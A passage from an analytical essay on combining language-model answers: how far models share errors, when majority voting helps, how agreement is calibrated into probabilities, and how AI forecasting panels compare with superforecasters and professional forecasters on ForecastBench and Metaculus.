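C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together. If the texts share patterns, the compressor can reuse them, and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the distance that remained after they shuffled each text's bytes, which left only differences in how the texts were ordered.

Pairs whose writing differed more in this way shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of test questions. The average rank correlation was −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. The baseline allows for tempting wrong options, estimated from the other 36 models, but not for some questions being harder overall, so part of the remaining excess may come from the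 questions. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen for its differences gives better answers.

### Filtered questions and faulty keys

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' most striking figure is an accuracy of 5.7% (2 out of 35) on the yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where coin tosses would get about half right. But the exam's organisers tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. When several models all fail a yes/no question, they must have given the same wrong answer, so this filter selects for unanimous mistakes, and anyone who knew about it could have scored 94% by choosing the opposite answers.

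The result still has some value because the five models in the study weren't used as the filter, yet they failed on the same questions as the models that were. But it is very weak evidence of how often a panel would be wrong on unfiltered yes/no questions.

Faulty answer keys, like the grading faults in Liu's experiment, make models appear to share more mistakes than they do. The effect is largest for the best models, because they make few real errors and so the false ones are a larger share of the total. Suppose 5% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. The true same-wrong-answer rate is 33%. The measured rate is 37% if the models are each right 60% of the time, but 78% if they are each right 90% of the time. Some of the rise with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found could therefore come from bad keys. Bad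 keys are unlikely to explain the whole result, since this example gives only 43% for models that are right 70% of the time, well below HELM's average of 60%.

Where researchers have checked, faulty answer keys were a minor cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, examined the questions that nearly all of their 15 models got wrong. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others were about a document that the models had not received or a ruling from after their training. Of the five questions that every model missed, one needed a missing document, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The other two look like real failures, in which the models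 chose a more specific option instead of "both" or "none".

### When voting helps

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help". On their 305 multiple-choice questions, a vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' rates, because a question that only one model missed could count as 100%.)

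But the average model in that panel scored 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Voting was clearly better than picking a model at random. It was worse than picking Gemini, but knowing to do that requires an answer key or a good record on similar questions.

Liu also compared panel voting with self-consistency, using each to choose among twelve solutions that Qwen3-235B produced for each problem. On AIME 2024, self-consistency, which picks the answer that most of the twelve solutions reached, was right on 36.7% of problems. Picking the answer that most of the four-model panel supported was right on 56.7%, which was also the share of problems where at least one of the twelve solutions was right. The gap was 7 points on olympiad mathematics, 1.4 on MATH-500, and a statistically insignificant 2.6 on graduate-level science. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is only six of 30 problems, and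 its exact size is doubtful because the scores in Liu's experiment were unusually low.

Some gain makes sense, because a vote among one model's samples cannot correct that model's habitual mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting among repeated samples did harm on 57% of 198 hard science problems for one family of small models and on 66% for another. With stronger models, a vote often changes nothing because the samples already agree. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), four leading models each gave the same answer in all five samples on at least 94% of the questions in a law-school admission test, and when a model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. A different model can correct such a repeated mistake only if it knows the right answer.

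If one model is more accurate than the others, the user might do best to consult that model alone. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. Similarly, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a stronger model could improve a weaker one's answers, but it did not find that the two together beat the stronger model alone. When Liu compared panels with repeated samples from models of the same average accuracy, the panels' advantage was 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024 but close to zero on AIME 2025 and the science questions.

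Weighting the votes can change this. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. A plain vote scored about 63%, below the best model's 75%. They then used how often each model gave each answer, rather than only its top choice, and gave more weight to models that tended to agree with the answers the whole group made probable. This raised the score to 76.9% without an answer key. The method assumes that models err independently for a given true answer, so models that share the same error could get too much weight.

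Voting works in mathematics most plausibly because a problem has many possible wrong answers and capable models usually get it right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead argue that it works because software can filter out wrong answers, not because agreement is a sign of truth, but Liu's panel gained from voting without such a filter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own data also fit the first explanation. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, far more than chance would produce with open-ended answers. Yet such failures are rare for capable models, and Liu's whole panel agreed on a wrong answer on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems. On yes/no questions, models that are wrong always agree with each other, because only one wrong answer is possible.

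Agreement can be informative even when a vote doesn't beat the best model. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option each time, their unanimous answers would still be right 95% of the time, which is better than Gemini's overall score.

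## Turning an agreement level into a probability of being right

An agreement level is a share of votes, and researchers have to compare it with the correct answers to learn how likely the agreed answer is to be right. In Manrique and colleagues' law test, for example, 100% agreement corresponded to at least a 95% probability of being right. Researchers can make this conversion in several ways, which differ in how many resolved questions they need and what they assume about the models' errors.

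### Counting by vote share

The simplest method is the count from step two of the proposal. Suppose a panel of five models has answered 400 resolved questions, with these results:

| Models in agreement | Questions | Consensus right | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 200 | 188 | 94% | 90–97% |
| 4 of 5 | 100 | 78 | 78% | 69–85% |
| 3 of 5 | 70 | 42 | 60% | 48–71% |
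| 2 of 5 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25–58% |

A new unanimous answer then gets a probability of 94%. The intervals allow for luck in which questions came up. The bottom row has only 30 questions, and 400 questions are not enough to settle whether three votes are better than two. Splitting the table by topic would leave fewer questions in each row.

Even after a perfect record, the true error rate may be above zero. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After n answers without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

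To show that its unanimous answers are wrong less than 1% of the time, a panel needs about 300 of them with no mistakes. The hypothetical panel is unanimous half the time, so it would need about 600 resolved questions. One mistake raises the requirement to about 470 unanimous answers. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and thirty questions about one election provide much less evidence than thirty independent questions.

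Someone who only needs to decide which answers to accept can use a conformal threshold instead of a probability. This is a cut-off chosen from resolved questions to limit errors. With either method, the agreement level is a good guide only if the new questions resemble the resolved ones.

### Ding's audit of high agreement

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often high agreement goes with a right answer. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples, 50 for each question they put to a model. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Most of the study therefore concerns the self-consistency of models that are now old.

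Ding measured how often each model agreed with itself and whether its majority answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship. On 77% of GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong (95% interval 40–56%). When mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. gpt-4.1, the larger model, repeated itself more than mini did but was no more accurate.

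Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content in every order on only 35% of questions.

A small follow-up tested whether Anthropic's Claude models share these errors. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 10 of 14 cases (71%), while their tendencies to pick certain letters would predict 38%. gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 10 of 15 cases (67%), against an expected 31%. gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched in 6 of 12 (50%), which could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

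These error rates may well be too high. Opus 4.7 was right on only 58% of the questions, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, scores 82.4% on the full GPQA Diamond set. Unless Ding's 48 questions were unusually hard, there was probably a problem with the prompts or the grading. Ding acknowledges that some questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which would also inflate the count of shared errors. The audit is good evidence that 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% probability of being right, but the 48% figure should not be applied to current models.

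### Fitting a curve

Counting works less well for forecasts, because few of them have exactly the same probability. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve to all the resolved questions at once:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* to give high probabilities to what happened. A slope *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, while a slope between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. The shift *b* moves every forecast up or down.

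The log odds of a unanimous vote are infinite, so they can't be used in the formula. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) keeps its forecasts at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. The same limit would work poorly for vote shares, because it would put five votes out of five much too far from four out of five. It is simpler to use the vote share itself in the formula instead of its log odds.

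The curve needs less data than a detailed table because it has only two adjustable numbers. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor. A panel that is right 94% of the time would make ten errors in about 170 questions.

Platt scaling works badly if the true relationship doesn't have the shape it assumes. *Isotonic regression* allows any curve that never falls. If answers with three votes were right more often than answers with four, it would merge the two groups and give both the combined rate. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the two methods and how much data each needs. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites it for the warning that isotonic regression is more prone than Platt scaling to overfitting, or fitting accidents in the data.

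The results in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) fit that warning. The system averages ten runs of a language model that searches for news, and this average had a Brier score of 0.1140 on a set of ForecastBench questions. Platt scaling fitted to the same kind of question improved the score to 0.1071, and isotonic regression to 0.1097. When the researchers fitted the corrections to a different set of questions, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain (0.1104) and isotonic regression about a seventh (0.1134). With more data, the choice of method may matter less. On 4,974 resolved questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports Brier scores of 0.0757 for Platt scaling and 0.0756 for isotonic regression, although the corrected forecasts did not come from language models.

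One curve can also be wrong for particular kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's nine sources, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small unless the data support larger ones. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits a curve for each group of questions and gives it a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group. The overall curve gets the rest, so the two curves count equally for a group with 50 resolved questions.

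Tests of these corrections can easily overstate how well they work. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* held out one forecast at a time, but the data used to fit the correction could still include forecasts of the same event from other dates. The paper warns that its results may therefore be too optimistic for new questions.

### What recalibration cannot change

A rising curve that converts agreement into probability never reverses the order of two forecasts, so it can't make a panel better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 but left its AUROC at 0.723.

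In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that keep these two qualities separate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating them starts with grouping the answers by stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its answers that were right, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. It measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall share, so it depends only on how often the answers are right.

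Panels A and B from the first section were both right 60% of the time, so each has an uncertainty of 0.24. When users treated the agreement level as a probability, Panel A scored 0.08 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.32, and Panel B scored 0.066 − 0.130 + 0.24, or about 0.18. Using measured rates instead reduces the first term to zero for both panels. Panel A then scores 0.24 and Panel B scores 0.11, a difference due entirely to resolution.

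Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used this decomposition to compare three signs that a model may be right: its stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and the output of a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The table covers 842 factual and mathematical questions for which all three were available. The models were right on 28% of them, which gives an uncertainty of 0.202.

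| Signal | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal activations | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration because it stayed close to the overall success rate. After recalibration, it stayed at or below 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type. Agreement was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution, which gave it the best Brier score. Choosing by calibration error alone would have meant picking the worst of the three signals. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and agreement was again measured as self-consistency.

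Better resolution requires new information, which a second model can sometimes supply. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pairs of weaker models, combined with learned weights, against single weaker models corrected by Platt scaling. The best corrected model did as well as the best pair in only two of 16 comparisons.

### Extremising averaged forecasts

Averaging several forecasts often gives a probability too close to 50%, even if each forecaster is well calibrated. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so both say there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads.

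If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is the right combined forecast. If they saw different flips, the second flip doubles the odds again, making them 4 to 1, and the right forecast is 4/5. Averaging the forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases, because it treats two pieces of evidence as if they were one.

*Extremising* corrects this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor d:

logit(p′) = d × (average of the forecasters' log odds)

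In the coin example, d should be 1 if the two forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different flips. For five forecasters who each saw a different flip, d should be 5. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the less information forecasters share, the more extremising is appropriate. You can't tell how much they share from the forecasts alone, since both forecasters say 2/3 either way. AI models that learned from similar text and found the same news articles are closer to people who saw the same flip, so there is reason to keep d near 1.

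You can fit the extremising factor d to resolved questions, because multiplying the average log odds by d is the same as Platt scaling them with slope d and no shift. Neyman and Roughgarden instead proposed a fixed value of √3, about 1.73, in 2022. Using that value as the Platt slope, without any fitting, improved *AIA Forecaster*'s Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The ten runs came from one system and probably shared most of their information, so I would not attribute the whole gain to pooled evidence.

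Much of it may have come from correcting individual forecasts that were too cautious. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the same factor on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the forecaster's score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

For the forecasts about colds in the first section, a factor of √3 would turn 7% into 1.1%. That would be justified only if the models had largely separate evidence, which seems unlikely. The formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, when it should push them away from the probability that was reasonable before anyone saw the evidence. If 5% of such ambitious health goals succeed, a forecast of 7% is above that starting probability, so extremising should raise it.

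### Weighting models without an answer key

Some models deserve more weight than others. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers errs when nobody knows the right answers. For a panel of AI models, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority answers as a provisional key.
2. Estimate each model's error rates against that key.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate models.
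4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

On a yes/no question, a vote from a model that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9. That outweighs five votes from models that are right 60% of the time, which together multiply the odds by 7.6. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends this method to open-ended questions by modelling how the answers relate in meaning.

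The method needs no resolved questions, which makes it attractive for questions that never resolve. But it assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer. If most of the panel shares a misconception, the method can treat the misconception as the correct answer and give less weight to the model that got it right.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, analysed a case in which every model is better than chance, but on true claims the models tend to agree with each other, usually on "true" but sometimes on "false". If half the claims are true and the models agree on "false" for a fifth of those, a method that assumes independence ends up wrong on 10% of all claims, however large the panel. Because the models agree less on false claims,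 a better method would treat very strong agreement on either answer as a sign that the claim is true.

Their alternative adds a term for each pair of models that tend to vote together, and lets these terms differ between true and false items. They tested it with six models that judged the relevance of passages, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries. It was right 90% of the time on relevance, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The fitting used no answer key, but used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task.

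Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, studied the same problem in repeated samples from one model. They collected 52,500 judgements from seven open models about whether an answer matched a reference answer, with ten samples per item. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten samples carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A Dawid-Skene-style statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for how often a language model accepts a wrong answer never contained the true value.

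Their fix, the *beta-binomial* model, draws a separate chance of acceptance for each item from a Beta distribution, as Liu's law does for difficulty. This requires estimating one more number, the correlation between samples of the same item. On the balanced question set, the new intervals contained the true rate in 19 of 21 cases. But they averaged 53 percentage points, about twelve times as wide as the old ones, so the samples often left the error rate largely unknown.

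The repair needs at least five samples per item to estimate the correlation, and it is still inaccurate when the correlation is very high. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, it underestimated a total error rate of 25% by about 19 percentage points. It also ranks items backwards if a model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so Zhang and Martinez recommend first checking for this with a small set of known answers. The repair would have to be extended further to work on a panel of different models, because they have different error rates.

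### Learning from the pattern of answers

A supervised combiner learns from resolved questions which patterns of agreement to trust. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Pranav Kallem trained one on the answers of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its inputs included the answers' similarity in meaning, which model produced each answer, the models' stated confidence, and another model's scores for the quality of the reasoning. It could therefore learn to choose a well-argued minority answer on some kinds of question.

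Kallem used about 3,200 questions for training and validation and 800 for testing, from four benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The best combiner was right on 60.3% of the test questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. It was also better calibrated. Of the answers to which it assigned a probability between 80% and 90%, about 78% were right, compared with about 65% for the best single model. In one version of the combiner, removing the measures of similarity between answers lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group of inputs did.

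These figures warrant caution. The paper describes taking 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions that has only 817. In one of its case studies, two models give a careful answer while a larger group repeats a myth, which is impossible with three models. The idea of a combiner is sound, but other studies need to confirm the size of the gain.

A combiner needs far more resolved questions than Platt scaling does, and what it learns may not apply to new kinds of question. Kallem also notes that it needs retraining or adapting whenever a model in the panel changes. This is a particular problem in forecasting because questions like those in *Kairosis* stay open for about five months. By the time enough of them have resolved to train a combiner, its users may have replaced the models in the panel.

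## Panels of language models against human crowds on resolved forecasts

Forecasting lets researchers compare a panel of models with a crowd of people who answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcome. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) made one of the first such comparisons. They took 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, on subjects ranging from interest rates to air quality in India. They asked each of twelve models for a probability three times within 48 hours of each question's opening, then compared the models' median forecast with the human median. The tournament had 925 participants, who could choose which questions to answer.

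The panel did better than someone who always says 50%, and its accuracy was not statistically different from the human crowd's. But 31 questions are too few to detect anything except a large difference. If the gap between the two crowds' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the average gap over 31 questions has a margin of error of about 0.05. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 220 questions.

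The panel also provided fewer independent forecasts than its size suggests. It included GPT-4 with and without web search, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, and both Llama 2 and a closely related model. The models also shared a bias toward "yes". Their average forecast was significantly above 50%, although about as many questions resolved "no" as "yes".

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Current comparisons use far more questions. Each round of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.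 The overall score weights the two kinds equally.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, which lets the organisers compare entrants who join at different times and answer different questions. On a market question, they subtract the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the forecaster predicts 70%, and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, and the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers use a statistical model to estimate every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill together from all the forecasters' scores.

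In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

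Cassi's system resembles a panel. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. This design partly answers a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 article, who objected that the article compared a single model with the median of a human crowd.

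As in the 2024 study, "indistinguishable" means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, though this weakness is less severe here. The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries gave values between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute itself described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

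The evidence for an AI lead is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Models have an advantage on these questions because they can look up large amounts of data and calculate how often similar events have happened.

### The 2024 superforecasters

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that every human forecast in the comparison dates from July 2024. The superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, but here they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

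The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through a chain of other models, each of which shared some questions with the next. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* were concerned about this.

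The published scores can also move when the forecasts do not. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted its scores into a *Brier Index*, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always saying 50%. For market questions, the formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

where C is the average squared error of market prices. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters had not got worse. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173, but C had risen by more than a third as harder questions resolved, and that lowered their index by 4.7 points.

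The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July announcement on 19 November. For now, ForecastBench supports the claim that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of individual superforecasters from 2024, but it does not show how they compare with a team of superforecasters working as they normally do.

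### Who improves on the market price?

Everyone who answers ForecastBench's market questions in the main competition, including the superforecasters, can see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst uses 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate that a forecaster who copied this price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard in August, 204 scored no better than that.

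Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only two appeared to beat the market at the usual threshold, Cassi's system by 0.0220 and the superforecasters by 0.0173. About 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had any advantage over it, about two would still appear to beat it by luck.

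The test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The adjusted scores use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, whereas Dominus describes a comparison with the earlier price that forecasters were shown. The later price is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so someone who copied the earlier price exactly would lose to the market by about 0.008. Some of the 442 may have lost for this reason alone.

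Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, the p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on market questions, and Dominus's data probably include many of the same questions.

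Skilled people may well forecast better than market prices, and one AI system may too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) adds a little evidence about skilled people. On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. These scores assumed a result in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. About 40% of the gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, so this is weak evidence for a general claim.

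### Why a panel that has seen the price is not an independent witness

Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 20% chance, and five models that see the price all answer between 19% and 21%. If the models would have repeated any price they saw, their agreement with the market adds no evidence, because once we know the price, their answers are equally likely whether or not the event is going to happen. The right probability is still whatever the market's record supports.

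Treating the models as independent can produce a large error. If the prior odds are even, a 20% forecast divides them by four. Five such forecasts, each based on separate evidence, would divide them by 1,024 and leave a probability of about 0.1%. If the five are copies of one forecast, the probability should stay at 20%.

GPT-4.5's forecasts closely tracked the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the two. The model gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not discuss whether newer systems do the same.

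The models' forecasts often resemble the market's. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and good forecasters working independently will give similar numbers when an event is almost certain.

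A better test gives the same models the same questions with and without the market price, as ForecastBench does with its own simple models, which cannot search for news. Dominus calculates that their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still worse than copying the price. If someone tested the reliability of a panel of these models with prices visible, they would mostly be measuring the market's reliability, and the result would be useless for questions that have no market.

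Schoenegger and colleagues found another reason to keep the human forecast out of the prompt. In a second study, they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their answers. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the model's original forecast with the human one was more accurate still. Someone who wants to use both can collect them separately and combine them afterwards, which also preserves the model's original answer as evidence.

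Models that can search the web may still find the market price after it is removed from the prompt. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 decision, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Consulting them may have been sensible, but because the system relied on them, its agreement with the market did not confirm that the market was right.

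The same problem affects agreement between models and people. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw the market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. If an AI panel and a group of superforecasters both answer 36% to such a question, they may agree because both saw the market price.

### Professional forecasters against teams of bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid some of these problems by using fresh human forecasts each season and hiding them from the AI systems, or bots. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, so neither side had much newer information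 than the other.

Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the two teams by a *head-to-head score*:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

If the professionals give an event a 50% chance, the bots give it 41%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the average score for each season, with the summer figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

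| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 99.7% |

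The large change came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The further improvement in summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The summer gap between bots and professionals was not significant either (p = 0.935), but the interval implied by that p-value, shown in the table, is rather wide, so either group could still have a real advantage of several points.

FutureEval avoids two of the problems Good Judgment raised with ForecastBench, since its human forecasts are current and its professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. However, all its questions resolve within months, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts but could find public market prices through web searches. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led bots "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons up to mid-2025 but not of 2026.

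Metaculus also trusts live tournaments more than backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of its analyses, notes that most claims that AI matches the best humans relied on questions that had already resolved, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced that result.

Individual professionals did better than one might expect from the team scores. In a combined ranking with the bots, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six, including the first four, in summer. The spring professionals also had the better forecast on 64% of questions, but the averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins.

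*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the open Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The Cup was still running then, and de Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies.

### Larger teams did worse

In summer 2026, the consensus of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while the consensus of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08. On average, the larger group gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

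This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that every juror is equally good. The median of 274 forecasts depends mainly on the 264 bots outside the top ten, and many of those were much weaker. Combining a few good bots did seem to help. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as Metaculus added lower-ranked bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the smaller teams were too small to show which size was best.

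Choosing the best ten bots requires resolved questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals had not answered, then tested the top ten on questions the professionals had answered, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the test questions. Without this separation, the team's score would have overstated its skill. Anyone relying on a panel's record needs to separate the questions in the same way, and the record applies only to that panel. The near-parity of the top ten is no reason to trust a consensus of whatever models are available.

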